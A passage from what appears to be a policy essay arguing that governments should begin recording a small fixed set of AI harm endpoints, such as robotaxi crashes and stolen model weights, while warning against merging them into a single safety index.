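The core also provides very little information about the largest risks. Robotaxi crashes could fall by 90 per cent over ten years while models became much better at designing pathogens, and no known mechanism links the two. A government that treated the core as a general measure of AI safety would be worse informed than one with no measure at all. To discourage such use, the publisher should never combine the rows into a single index.

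These drawbacks are real, but the alternative is to keep producing totals that nobody can compare. There is also demand for better estimates. Of 44 AI risk and safety professionals surveyed by Mengesha and colleagues, 95 per cent said they would use other people's estimates of trends in harm if the methods were sound. A small core of fixed endpoints seems worth having even if it covers only robotaxis and stolen weights at first, because it takes up little of the report and lets people measure other things too.

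Waiting for perfect definitions would be a mistake. If governments start recording a core set of endpoints in 2027, the data could show by the early 2030s whether those harms are becoming less common. If they spend those years improving the wording instead, many of the events will leave no usable record.
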